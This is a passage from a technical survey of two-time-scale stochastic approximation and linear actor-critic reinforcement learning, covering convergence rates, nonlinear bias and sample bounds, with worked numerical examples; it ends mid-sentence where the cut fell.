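Borkar's theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't give a rate. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that, for linear updates, the inner model's noise does not slow the outer model's convergence, even though the inner model takes larger steps, which let in more noise. This noise can slow the outer model if the updates are curved, and work from 2024 to 2026 has largely settled when it does.

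### The linear case

Konda and Tsitsiklis study the recursion

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k\big(b_1+A_{11}x_k+A_{12}y_k+M_{k+1}\big),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\beta_k\big(b_2+A_{21}x_k+A_{22}y_k+N_{k+1}\big),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants and the noise terms have mean zero, a fixed covariance and no dependence between steps. As in the previous section, all eigenvalues of $A_{22}$ and of $\Delta=A_{11}-A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}A_{21}$ must have negative real parts. In the game introduced there, these two matrices are the numbers $-1$ and $-3$.

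Their main result is a shortcut for computing the outer error. Pretend that the inner model solves its own noisy equation exactly at every step, $0=b_2+A_{21}x+A_{22}y+N$, and substitute the solution into the outer update. This leaves a recursion in one variable,

$$\bar x_{k+1}=\bar x_k+\alpha_k\big(\Delta(\bar x_k-x^*)+M_{k+1}-A_{12}A_{22}^{-1}N_{k+1}\big).$$

Running this recursion requires knowing the matrices, but the covariance of $x_k-x^*$, divided by $\alpha_k$, tends to the same limit here as in the real algorithm. The scaled error $(x_k-x^*)/\sqrt{\alpha_k}$ also converges in distribution to a normal with this limit as its covariance.

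For the game, add independent noise of variance 1 to each player's direction. The shortcut gives $y=2x+N$, so the outer direction becomes $-3x+M-2N$, with a noise variance of $1+4=5$. If $\alpha_k=\alpha_0/k$, the mean squared error of $x$ (the squared distance to the solution, averaged over runs) approaches

$$\frac{5\alpha_0^2}{(6\alpha_0-1)\,k}\qquad\text{for }\alpha_0>\tfrac16 .$$

With $\alpha_0=1$ this is $1/k$. After a million updates the typical error is 0.001, and about 95% of runs end within 0.002 of the solution. The best choice, $\alpha_0=1/3$, gives $0.56/k$. If $\alpha_0$ is below $1/6$, the pull towards 0 is too weak to make the effect of the starting point shrink as fast as $1/k$. With $\alpha_0=0.1$, for example, the squared error falls only as $k^{-0.6}$.

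This formula does not contain the inner step size. If $\beta_k=k^{-0.6}$, then after a million updates $y$ fluctuates around its best response with a standard deviation of about 0.011. This is eleven times the error in $x$, but it does not make the error in $x$ larger. Han, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Time Decoupled Convergence in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, call this decoupled convergence because each variable's squared error depends only on its own step size, with order $\alpha_k$ for the outer variable and $\beta_k$ for the inner one.

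### Why the inner noise averages out

Let $u_k=y_k-y^*(x_k)$ be the inner model's distance from its best response. In the game, apart from the small movement of $x$, it follows $u_{k+1}=(1-\beta_k)u_k+\beta_kN_{k+1}$. Rearranging gives

$$u_k=N_{k+1}+\frac{u_k-u_{k+1}}{\beta_k}.$$

The outer direction contains $-2u_k$, so both terms on the right enter the outer update. The first is fresh noise, which averages out just as the outer model's own noise does. The second consists of differences between neighbouring values, which almost cancel when summed over many steps because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Using only the size of $u_k$ in a proof would ignore this cancellation and give an outer squared error of order $\beta_k$.

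Counting steps shows the same effect. A larger $\beta$ makes the inner deviations larger, with a typical size of $\sqrt{\beta/2}$, but also briefer, since each lasts about $1/\beta$ steps. These changes offset each other, so the sum of the deviations over $n$ steps has a variance of about $n$ regardless of $\beta$.

These results concern the long run, but Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that the early phase does depend on the inner step sizes. Large inner steps can make $y$ oscillate, while a large ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ makes the early phase last longer. They recommend letting the ratio fall quickly without making the inner steps large, and say that it appears difficult to be more precise. They also compare the method with a single-speed one and find that both reach the same smallest limiting covariance for the outer variable if the updates may be multiplied by the best possible matrices.

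### Averaging as a special case

A well-known technique for noisy optimisation, Polyak-Ruppert averaging, follows from the same result. Suppose the task is to solve $Ay=b$ using only noisy measurements of $b-Ay$. The inner update is the ordinary one, $y_{k+1}=y_k+\beta_k(b-Ay_k+N_{k+1})$, and the outer variable is the running average of the inner one:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,(y_k-x_k).$$

This is a two-time-scale method as long as $\beta_k$ shrinks more slowly than $1/k$. By the shortcut, $x_k$ behaves like a plain average of the values $A^{-1}(b+N)$. The covariance of $x_k$ is therefore $A^{-1}\Gamma(A^{-1})^{\top}/k$, where $\Gamma$ is the covariance of the noise, which is known to be the best possible covariance for $x_k$.

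Averaging helps most when the curvature is small and unknown. For example, with $A=0.1$, $b=0$ and noise of variance 1, steps of $1/k$ without averaging reduce the squared error only like $k^{-0.2}$, so a starting error of 1 still contributes about 0.06 after a million updates. To reach the rate $1/k$, the steps would have to be larger than $5/k$, and choosing them requires knowing $A$. With averaging and inner steps of $k^{-0.6}$, which can be chosen without knowing $A$, the squared error is about $100/k$, or 0.0001 after a million updates. The two speeds only improve the rate here, since $y$ converges by itself.

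Mokkadem and Pelletier (2006), in *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms*, added averaging to a two-time-scale method. Averaging both variables over $n$ steps makes both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the inner variable's larger steps no longer slow its convergence.

### Bounds for a finite number of steps

The results so far describe behaviour in the limit, but training stops after finitely many steps. *Finite Time Analysis of Linear Two-timescale Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Kaledin, Naumov and colleagues, 2020) bounds the errors at every step. Under suitable step sizes, the part of the bound that depends on the starting point vanishes faster than $1/k$. The remaining part is of order $\alpha_k$ for the outer variable and $\beta_k$ for the inner one. The paper also shows that the outer error cannot shrink faster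 than order $\alpha_k$.

The bounds of Kaledin and colleagues also cover noise from a Markov chain, the usual case in reinforcement learning. Correlated noise affects only the constants, not the rates, and the constants grow with the chain's mixing time. Earlier analyses with such noise had reached only $k^{-2/3}$ for the outer variable, partly, according to Kaledin and colleagues, because they used one combined quantity to control both errors. Kaledin and colleagues instead bounded each error separately, along with the correlation between them. They also did without the projection step that several earlier proofs had needed to keep the parameters in a fixed region. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri, 2024) then sharpened the constants, and according to Han and colleagues, the leading terms of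 its bounds are asymptotically optimal.

Finite-time theory for averaged iterates came later. *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the distribution of the scaled errors is from normal after $n$ steps. With well-chosen step sizes, the gap is of order $n^{-1/4}$, so the expected error of both averages is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Without averaging, an inner model with step sizes $k^{-0.6}$ has an error of order $k^{-0.3}$. After a million steps, $k^{-0.3}$ is about 0.016, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001. The result covers linear updates whose noise has mean zero given the past, which excludes Markov chain noise.

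### Non-linear systems that contract

A map is a contraction if it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point. Most convergence rates for non-linear systems assume two contractions. In Chandak (2025), *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, each update moves $x$ or $y$ part of the way towards a target. The inner target must be a contraction in $y$ for every fixed $x$, which guarantees exactly one best response. The outer target must be a contraction in $x$ once the best response has been substituted, which guarantees exactly one solution. Gradient descent-ascent meets both conditions when the loss is smooth, strongly convex in the minimising player's variable and strongly concave in the maximising player's variable.

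Mokkadem and Pelletier showed in 2006 that decoupling also holds in smooth non-linear systems, but only in the limit and only if the algorithm is already known to converge. Early finite-time rates were slower. Thinh Doan's analysis gave a squared error of order $k^{-2/3}$, and *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2025) takes that analysis as its baseline.

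Chandak improved this to $k^{-a}$ without changing the algorithm, using outer steps of order $1/k$ and inner steps of order $k^{-a}$, for any $a$ between ½ and 1. The improvement comes from a step in the proof that subtracts from $x_k$ a running average of the outer noise it has received, leaving a variable whose noise decays. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) instead changes the algorithm to average the noisy update directions before using them, and reaches $1/k$.

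When $a$ is close to 1, Chandak's rate is almost $1/k$, but the two time scales hardly separate because their ratio is of order $k^{1-a}$. Over a million steps, this ratio grows by a factor of about 250 at $a=0.6$ but only 1.15 at $a=0.99$. Chandak also proves the full $1/k$ rate when both step sizes are of order $1/k$, provided their constant ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

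Convergence can be faster when the noise fades near the solution. Chen and colleagues assume that the noise variance shrinks with the distance to the solution, as happens when a model is large enough to fit all its data exactly. If the variance is at most proportional to the squared distance, the error falls exponentially.

### Curvature leaves a bias

Han and colleagues proved the first finite-time decoupled rates for non-linear systems, assuming the updates are close to linear near the solution. They also constructed an example in which the inner update and the best response are both linear, but a non-linear outer update alone slows the outer variable's convergence.

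Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, found how much non-linearity the rate can bear. They take outer steps of order $1/k$ and inner steps of order $k^{-a}$ with $a$ between ½ and 1, and write $e_k=x_k-x^*$ for the outer error. Near the solution the system then looks like

$$u_{k+1}=(I-\beta_kA)\,u_k+\beta_kN_{k+1},\qquad e_{k+1}=(I-\alpha_kB)\,e_k+\alpha_k\big(Hu_k+R(u_k)+M_{k+1}\big).$$

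The matrices $A$ and $B$ pull the two errors towards zero. The inner error leaks into the outer update through a linear term, $Hu_k$, and a remainder, $R(u_k)$, whose size is at most a constant times $\|u_k\|^{1+\rho}$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A function with a kink, such as $|u|$, has $\rho=0$. The ordinary curvature of a smooth function, such as $u^2$, has $\rho=1$. Sarkar and Aggarwal prove that

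$$\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2\;\le\;C\,\big(k^{-1}+k^{-a(1+\rho)}\big).$$

The linear term adds only to the $1/k$ part of the bound, because the cancellation described above still applies. The inner error is positive about as often as it is negative, so a linear function of it averages to zero. But $|u|$ and $u^2$ are never negative, so their averages are positive and push the outer model in the same direction at every step, which more averaging cannot remove. Since $u_k$ is typically of size $k^{-a/2}$, this push is of size $k^{-a(1+\rho)/2}$, and its square is the second term of the bound.

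The table gives the value of the bracketed expression for $a=0.6$ after a million steps. It omits the constant $C$, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Remainder | $\rho$ | $k^{-1}+k^{-a(1+\rho)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kinked (merely Lipschitz) | 0 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| In between | 0.5 | 5 in a million |
| Smooth | 1 | about 1 in a million |

At $a=0.6$, the outer model keeps its full rate of $1/k$ when $\rho$ is at least 2/3. If $\rho=1$, it keeps this rate for every permitted $a$. With a kink and $a=0.6$, the rate expression would take ten billion steps to fall to $10^{-6}$, instead of one million.

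Adding $|y-2x|$ to the outer direction puts a kink in the game without changing the nested problem. The new term is zero whenever $y$ is at its best response, so the outer equation is still $\dot x=-3x$. But with noise of variance 1, $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=k^{-0.6}$, the average of $|y-2x|$ after a million steps is about 0.009, which keeps $x$ about 0.003 above the solution. The mean squared error is then about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ without the kink. The method can therefore converge at different rates on two problems with the same best response and the same outer function, because the outer update also depends on the values of the outer direction near the best response.

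Sarkar and Aggarwal also prove that no better analysis can remove the slower term. In a one-variable example with normally distributed noise, no linear leakage and $R(u)$ proportional to $|u|^{1+\rho}$, the squared error is at least of order $k^{-a(1+\rho)}$. This is a worst case, since a remainder such as $u|u|$ takes opposite values at $u$ and $-u$, which can cancel on average. The result carries over to general non-linear systems only while training stays near the solution, and it requires separate bounds on the size of the errors there.

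### Subtracting the bias

The lower bound applies to the standard update, and a different update can beat it. Sarkar and Aggarwal add a third variable that keeps a running estimate of the push,

$$m_{k+1}=m_k+\gamma_k\big(R(u_k)-m_k\big),$$

and subtract $m_k$ from the outer direction. The step size $\gamma_k$ lies between those of the two models. For $a=0.6$ and a kinked remainder, it can be $k^{-0.7}$. The difference $R(u_k)-m_k$ equals $(m_{k+1}-m_k)/\gamma_k$, so what is left of the push is again a series of differences that nearly cancel, just as the linear leakage did. The outer squared error returns to order $1/k$ for every $\rho$.

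The tracker needs to observe $R(u_k)$, which is impossible in most real problems. Training gives the outer direction at the current $x$ and $y$, but the remainder is part of the difference between that direction and the one at the best response, which is unknown. In the game, we can compute $|y-2x|$ only because we know the formula $y^*(x)=2x$, and that formula makes the inner player unnecessary. Sarkar and Aggarwal suggest several ways around this, such as freezing the outer model while collecting a batch of inner steps. Freezing it would bring back some of the waiting that two-time-scale methods were meant to avoid.

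### Constant step sizes

With constant steps, the errors stop shrinking at some level, and the question is how high that level is. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, answer it for non-linear systems with Markov noise, including noise that depends on the current parameters, as when a policy generates its own data. They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region. The influence of the starting point dies away exponentially, after which the squared errors of both variables are at most of order

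$$\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta^2}.$$

When $\alpha\le\beta^{3/2}$, the first term dominates, and Lamouri and colleagues give an example in which the outer squared error is of order $\beta$. For linear systems, earlier work by Kwon and colleagues gives the corresponding bound $\alpha+\beta^2$. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.001$, these expressions are of order 0.01 for non-linear systems and 0.001 for linear ones. Cutting $\alpha$ by a further factor of ten reduces the linear figure to 0.0002 but leaves the non-linear one unchanged. Reducing the error in a non-linear system may therefore require smaller inner steps as well as smaller outer ones. In the kinked game, for example, $x$ settles on average about 0.019 from the solution at $\beta=0.01$, however small the outer step is.

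Smoothness seems to matter here too. In a numerical example with a differentiable outer direction, the outer squared error was smaller than the general bound. Lamouri and colleagues suspect that differentiability explains this, which fits Sarkar and Aggarwal's account. For twice-differentiable systems, they also bound the bias, the distance between the average position and the solution. The bias is of order $\beta$ when $\alpha\le\beta^{3/2}$, so it contributes only $\beta^2$ to the squared error. Lamouri and colleagues leave open whether a different proof could remove the term $\alpha^2/\beta^2$. The only example they found in which it appears breaks their assumptions about the outer update.

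### A single, stable best response

All these rates require the inner problem to have exactly one solution for each setting of the outer model, and the inner update to converge to it. The local results require this only near the solution, so they hold only once training has come close to it.

*Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025) relaxes the contraction assumption on the outer target map, requiring only that the map never move two points further apart. This allows multiple solutions, and the outer variable still converges to the solution set. The rate guarantee now applies to the squared distance between the outer variable and its target, which falls at a rate just short of $k^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 after a million steps, compared with $10^{-6}$ under contraction.

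Chandak keeps the contraction assumption for the inner model. The inner error $u_k$ is well defined only when the best response is unique, so none of these rates applies directly when the inner model is a neural network with many minima.

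## Actor-critic learning with a linear critic

Actor-critic methods date from 1983, but they had no satisfactory convergence proof until the late 1990s. Konda (2002), in the doctoral thesis *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives two reasons. First, a critic has to observe a policy for a long time to evaluate it accurately, but the actor keeps changing the policy. Second, a critic that only approximates the value function makes errors, perhaps large ones, so it isn't clear that following it improves the policy.

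Konda and Borkar (1999), in *Actor-critic–type learning algorithms for Markov decision processes*, handled the changing policy by having the critic learn on a faster time scale than the actor. Their algorithms store values and policies in lookup tables, with an entry for every state. A table has no approximation error, but it is infeasible for large problems, since a state described by just 30 yes-or-no facts can take more than a billion values.

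Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2000), replaced the table with a linear critic,

$$Q_w(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_m\phi_m(s,a),$$

where the features $\phi_i$ are given functions and the critic learns only the weights $w_i$. Such a critic can be badly wrong about the value function. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that this need not matter, because the actor uses only a small part of the value function, and one can choose the features so that the critic gets that part right.

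### The gradient as an inner product

Konda and Tsitsiklis maximise the average reward per step, $J(\theta)$, instead of a discounted return. (They write it as minimising an average cost.) Let $\eta_\theta(s,a)$ be the fraction of time that policy $\pi_\theta$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is now the total future reward in excess of the average, starting from $s$ and $a$. The score function $\psi_i(s,a)=\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)/\partial\theta_i$ measures how strongly the actor's $i$-th parameter affects the probability of that action. The policy gradient is then

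$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{s,a}\eta_\theta(s,a)\,Q_\theta(s,a)\,\psi_i(s,a)=\langle Q_\theta,\psi_i\rangle_\theta .$$

In the last expression, $Q_\theta$ and $\psi_i$ are vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and their inner product is the sum of the products of their entries, weighted by $\eta_\theta$. So the gradient depends on $Q_\theta$ only through its inner products with the score functions $\psi_i$.

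Now let $\Pi Q_\theta$ be the projection of $Q_\theta$ onto the span of the score functions, meaning the weighted sum of score functions that lies closest to $Q_\theta$. What the projection leaves out is perpendicular to every score function, so

$$\langle Q_\theta,\psi_i\rangle_\theta=\langle \Pi Q_\theta,\psi_i\rangle_\theta .$$

An actor that replaces $Q_\theta$ with its projection still gets the exact gradient. With a million state-action pairs and 50 actor parameters, $Q_\theta$ has a million entries, but the critic needs only 50 weights.

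The same argument works for any features that are compatible with the policy, meaning that their span contains the score functions. Sutton and colleagues independently found this condition at the same time.

### A check with two actions

An example problem has one state and two actions, with rewards of 5 and 2. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and takes the first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward is $J=2+3p$. Its true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $3p(1-p)$, which equals 0.5625 at $p=0.75$.

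The score function is $1-p=0.25$ for the first action and $-p=-0.75$ for the second. Suppose a critic with this one feature fits the rewards 5 and 2 by least squares, counting each action as often as the policy takes it. The best weight is

$$w=\frac{0.75\cdot5\cdot0.25-0.25\cdot2\cdot0.75}{0.75\cdot0.25^2+0.25\cdot0.75^2}=\frac{0.5625}{0.1875}=3,$$

which gives fitted values of 0.75 and −2.25. Both are too low by 4.25, the policy's average reward. The resulting gradient is $0.75\cdot0.75\cdot0.25+0.25\cdot2.25\cdot0.75=0.5625$, which is exactly right. The table compares this critic with two others that also have one feature each.

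| Feature (first action, second action) | Fitted values | Mean squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function (0.25, −0.75) | 0.75, −2.25 | 18.1 | 0.5625 (exact) |
| Indicator of first action (1, 0) | 5, 0 | 1.0 | 0.9375 |
| Indicator of second action (0, 1) | 0, 2 | 18.8 | −0.375 |

The second critic is by far the most accurate, but its gradient is two thirds too large. The third is about as inaccurate as the compatible one, and its gradient has the wrong sign, so the actor would learn to take the worse action. A critic can therefore give a good gradient without having a low error, and a low error doesn't guarantee a good gradient unless it is very small. The quality of the gradient depends on whether the critic's error is perpendicular to the score functions.

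### The algorithm

The actor and critic learn from a single continuing run. Suppose the agent took action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ and received reward $r_k$. Each round then has five steps.

1. The environment moves to $s_{k+1}$, and the actor draws $a_{k+1}$ from its current policy.
2. The critic moves its estimate $\hat J_k$ of the average reward a little towards $r_k$.
3. The critic computes the temporal difference, which is the gap between its old estimate and the improved one that the new data allow:

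$$\delta_k=r_k-\hat J_k+Q_{w_k}(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})-Q_{w_k}(s_k,a_k).$$

4. The critic updates its weights by $w_{k+1}=w_k+\beta_k\,\delta_k\,z_k$ and then updates $z_k$.
5. The actor updates its policy by

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha_k\,\Gamma(w_k)\,Q_{w_k}(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})\,\psi(s_{k+1},a_{k+1}).$$

The vector $z_k$ is the eligibility trace, a record of recent features that lets the current prediction error correct the estimates for earlier states. In TD(λ), with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the update is $z_{k+1}=\lambda z_k+\phi(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})$. With $\lambda=0.9$, a feature from ten steps ago still has a weight of about 0.35. In TD(1), the trace adds up all features since the last visit to a chosen state $s^*$, without decay, and starts again at the next visit.

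The factor $\Gamma(w_k)$ shrinks the actor's step when the critic's weights are large. Early in training the weights may be large and wrong, and the smaller step keeps the actor from moving far in a bad direction.

The step sizes must satisfy the conditions of Borkar's theorem. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2003) also requires $\sum_k(\alpha_k/\beta_k)^d$ to be finite for some $d>0$, a slightly stronger condition than $\alpha_k/\beta_k\to0$. For example, $\alpha_k=1/k$ and $\beta_k=k^{-2/3}$ satisfy it with $d=4$. If the ratio falls only like $1/\log k$, the sum diverges for every $d$. Konda notes, however, that a ratio tending to zero is enough when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

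### Why a linear critic converges on its own policy's data

The best response of a TD critic is the point where its average update is zero. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved, for a fixed policy, that this point exists, is unique and attracts the critic. The proof is simplest with a discount factor $\gamma$ and $\lambda=0$.

Let $(Pf)(s,a)$ be the average of $f$ at the next state and action, and let $\|f\|^2=\sum\eta_\theta f^2$, which gives more weight to frequently visited pairs. Applying $P$ never increases this norm. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $\|Pf\|^2$ is at most the average of $f^2$ one step later. Because $\eta_\theta$ is the policy's long-run distribution, it is unchanged after one step, so this average equals $\|f\|^2$.

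The Bellman update turns an estimate $f$ into $r+\gamma Pf$, which shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its original value. Projecting the results back onto the span of the features cannot increase this distance. The projected Bellman update is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. If the features are linearly independent, exactly one weight vector $w^*$ produces this fixed point.

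TD learning takes small noisy steps instead of applying the whole update, but the same inequality shows that the steps go the right way. Let $f$ be the difference between the current estimate and the fixed point. The average update direction $v(w)$ satisfies

$$(w-w^*)\cdot v(w)=-\|f\|^2+\gamma\langle f,Pf\rangle_\theta\le-(1-\gamma)\|f\|^2,$$

so on average the weights move towards $w^*$ from anywhere.

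A two-state example shows why the data have to come from the policy itself. State A always leads to B. State B leads back to A with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put, so the process is in B ten times as often as in A. All rewards are zero, $\gamma=0.9$, and the critic values A at $w$ and B at $2w$, so the correct weight is 0. In A, the target is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$, and each update moves $w$ away from 0 by $0.8w$ times the step size. In B, the average target is $1.71w$, less than the current value of $2w$, and the average update moves $w$ towards 0 by $0.58w$ times the step size. With ten updates in B for each one in A, the average update is about $-0.45w$ times the step size, and the critic converges. If training used both states equally often, the average update would be $+0.11w$ times the step size, and the weight would grow without limit.

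The fixed point differs somewhat from the projection needed for the actor's update. By the Pythagorean theorem and the contraction, its distance from the true value function is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best linear fit. For $\gamma=0.9$ this factor is about 2.3. An eligibility trace strengthens the contraction, which lowers the factor to about 1.14 at $\lambda=0.9$ and to 1 at $\lambda=1$, where the fixed point is the projection itself.

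The average-reward setting has no discount factor to provide the contraction. Adding a constant to every value leaves the temporal difference unchanged, so the data cannot determine that constant. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore require the features to remain linearly independent after each feature's average is subtracted. For functions with average zero, the mixing of the Markov chain plays the role of the discount, because predictions far ahead approach the long-run average exponentially fast.

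All this assumes a fixed policy. When the actor changes the policy, the distribution $\eta_\theta$, the norm and the fixed point also change. Konda proved that if the actor changes slowly enough, a linear critic tracks its moving fixed point with an error that tends to zero. The critic's weights also stay bounded. Two assumptions of Borkar's theorem are that the inner model has a single attracting equilibrium and that its parameters stay bounded. Here, both follow from linearity and the conditions on the features and the Markov chain.

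### What the theorem guarantees

The 2003 theorem requires every action to have positive probability in every state, and the score functions to be bounded and change smoothly with $\theta$. The process must keep returning to the state $s^*$ with a minimum frequency that holds for every policy, even if the policy changes at each step. Konda and Tsitsiklis count the general form of this condition, which also covers continuous states, among their most restrictive assumptions. The features must be compatible and remain linearly independent by a fixed margin for all $\theta$.

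That margin is restrictive because, in the two-action example, the average squared score is $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the policy approaches certainty. Every bounded feature has this problem, since the difference between the actions cannot be estimated from data that hardly ever include the second one. One remedy is to keep $p$ between 0.01 and 0.99 and use the feature $(1-p,-p)$, which stays proportional to the score function without vanishing.

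Under these conditions, Konda and Tsitsiklis prove with probability 1 that

$$\liminf_{k\to\infty}\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|=0\quad\text{with a TD(1) critic.}$$

The result for TD(λ) is weaker. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a $\lambda<1$ close enough to 1 that the limit inferior is below $\varepsilon$.

A limit inferior of zero means that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again but may grow in between. Konda calls the corresponding result in the thesis "quite weak" and suggests strengthening it by projecting the actor's parameters back into a bounded region whenever they leave it. The 2000 paper has a version of this stronger result for TD(1), in which the gradient tends to zero if the actor's parameters stay bounded.

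The simple form of Borkar's theorem requires the outer equation to have a single attracting point, but the proof for the actor does not. Once the critic tracks its fixed point, each actor step raises $J$ by roughly the actor's step size times the squared gradient, apart from errors that become negligible. The step sizes sum to infinity, so if the gradient stayed above some positive level forever, $J$ would rise without limit, which is impossible because the average reward is bounded.

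In linear actor-critic methods, the critic must be linear in its weights, but the policy need not be linear and the actor's problem need not be convex. The objective $J$ may have any number of local maxima and flat stretches. Even a neural policy fits the scheme in principle, because its score functions, the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights, can serve as the critic's features. The difficulty is satisfying the uniform conditions. For example, the score functions are linearly dependent whenever two hidden units have identical weights. They are always linearly dependent if every action has its own bias, because raising all the biases by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged.

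Because the problem may be non-convex, the convergence result concerns only the gradient. Konda and Tsitsiklis state that a gradient-based method gives no reason to expect the globally best policy, though they write that in practice a vanishing gradient will usually mean a local optimum. A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. In the two-action example, the gradient at $p=0.001$ is only 0.003, but the policy earns 2.003 per step when almost 5 is available.

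### Bias, noise and the choice of λ

TD(1) has the stronger guarantee, but a smaller $\lambda$ reduces noise. A TD(1) trace accumulates everything since the last visit to $s^*$, which can be a very long time in a large problem. For this reason, Konda and Tsitsiklis expected $\lambda<1$ to do better in practice. Konda later calculated, partly by informal arguments, that when both methods update once per episode, an actor with a TD(1) critic has the same asymptotic variance as a policy-gradient method with no critic. A faster method therefore needs $\lambda<1$, which biases the gradient.

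Konda bounds this bias by a constant times

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}\,\|V_\theta-\hat V_\theta\|,$$

where $V_\theta$ is the true value of each state, $\hat V_\theta$ is the critic's limiting estimate of it, and $\rho<1$ reflects how slowly the Markov chain forgets its past. The bias is small if the critic represents state values well, if $\lambda$ is close to 1, or if the chain mixes fast. For a slow chain with $\rho=0.9$, the fraction is 1 at $\lambda=0$, 0.53 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.09 at $\lambda=0.99$. With $\rho=0.5$ it is already down to 0.18 at $\lambda=0.9$.

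The bound also shows that the score functions alone make poor features when $\lambda<1$. In every state, the scores average to zero over the policy's actions. A critic built only from them can express how much better one action is than another, but it gives every state an average value of zero. The next-state term in the temporal difference therefore also averages to zero. With $\lambda=0$ the critic learns only immediate rewards, and in general it weights a reward $j$ steps ahead by $\lambda^j$. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives nothing now but 3 at the next step. The critic ranks the first action higher whenever $\lambda$ is below one third.

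Konda fixes this by adding features that depend only on the state. The critic then learns both the state values and the advantage of each action over the policy's average.

The thesis tests this on a parking problem. A driver passes 200 spaces on the way to a destination. Each is free with probability 0.05, parking in space $x$ costs $x$, and a driver who reaches the end without parking pays 100 for a garage. The best rule is to take the first free space numbered 35 or lower. The actor learns a randomised version of this rule, for which the best threshold is 35.7.

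| Method | λ | Episodes run | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor only | 1 | 10,000 | 35.92 |
| Actor only | 0.7 | 10,000 | 26.75 |
| Actor and critic | 0.7 | 5,000 | 36.3 |

Without a critic, the unbiased method took about 8,000 episodes to settle, while the method with the smaller $\lambda$ converged quickly to a poor answer. Adding a critic with just two features, a score function and a rough guess at the shape of the state values, removed most of the bias and kept most of the speed. Konda shows a single run per method on one small problem with one actor parameter, so the results are more an illustration of the trade-off than a measurement of it. The critic's features also drew on knowledge of what good parking policies look like.

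In the same experiment, the actor's threshold settled while the critic's weights were still fluctuating, as expected from the rate theory of Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004).

### How many samples

None of these theorems limits how long training takes. Finite-time bounds came much later, and their headline numbers depend on what $\varepsilon$ stands for.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2026) review the main results in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*. Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-time-scale method with a linear critic needs about $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find an approximate stationary point. Chen and Zhao (2023) reduced this to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with a single time scale, where the ratio of the two step sizes stays constant. In both results, $\varepsilon$ bounds the expected squared length of the gradient, apart from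 a remainder due to the critic's limited features. For a gradient of length 0.1, $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the two bounds are 100,000 and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants.

The actor's step size accounts for the difference. Over $T$ steps of size $T^{-a}$, the gains add up to about $T^{1-a}$ times the average squared gradient. The total gain cannot exceed the range of $J$, so the average squared gradient is at most of order $T^{-(1-a)}$, provided the critic's errors are no larger. Steps of size $T^{-0.6}$ give the exponent 2.5, and steps of size $T^{-0.5}$ give 2. Making the actor much slower than the critic makes the critic's error easier to control, but the actor then makes less progress per sample.

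Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods with one time scale predate these rates. Di Castro and Meir (2010) proved convergence for an online method whose actor and critic learn at similar speeds. The trade-off is that the method is only guaranteed to converge to a neighbourhood of a local maximum.

Sample bounds can be compared by their exponents only when $\varepsilon$ measures the same quantity. The natural actor-critic method of Khodadadian and colleagues (2023) needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, a much worse exponent than that of Wu and colleagues, but its $\varepsilon$ is the gap to the best possible return, while theirs bounds the squared gradient. In the two-action example, the policy with $p=0.001$ has a squared gradient of about $10^{-5}$, so it meets Wu and colleagues' criterion at $\varepsilon=0.001$, although its gap to the optimum is almost 3.

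Panda and Bhatnagar bound yet another quantity, the distance between the actor's parameters and the optimum $\theta^*$. Earlier bounds hold on average over runs. Theirs holds with high probability, and for all times after some starting point $n_0$ at once, so it also excludes late excursions. With actor steps of order $1/k$ and critic steps of order $k^{-1/2}$, the distance at every step $k\ge n_0$ is at most of order

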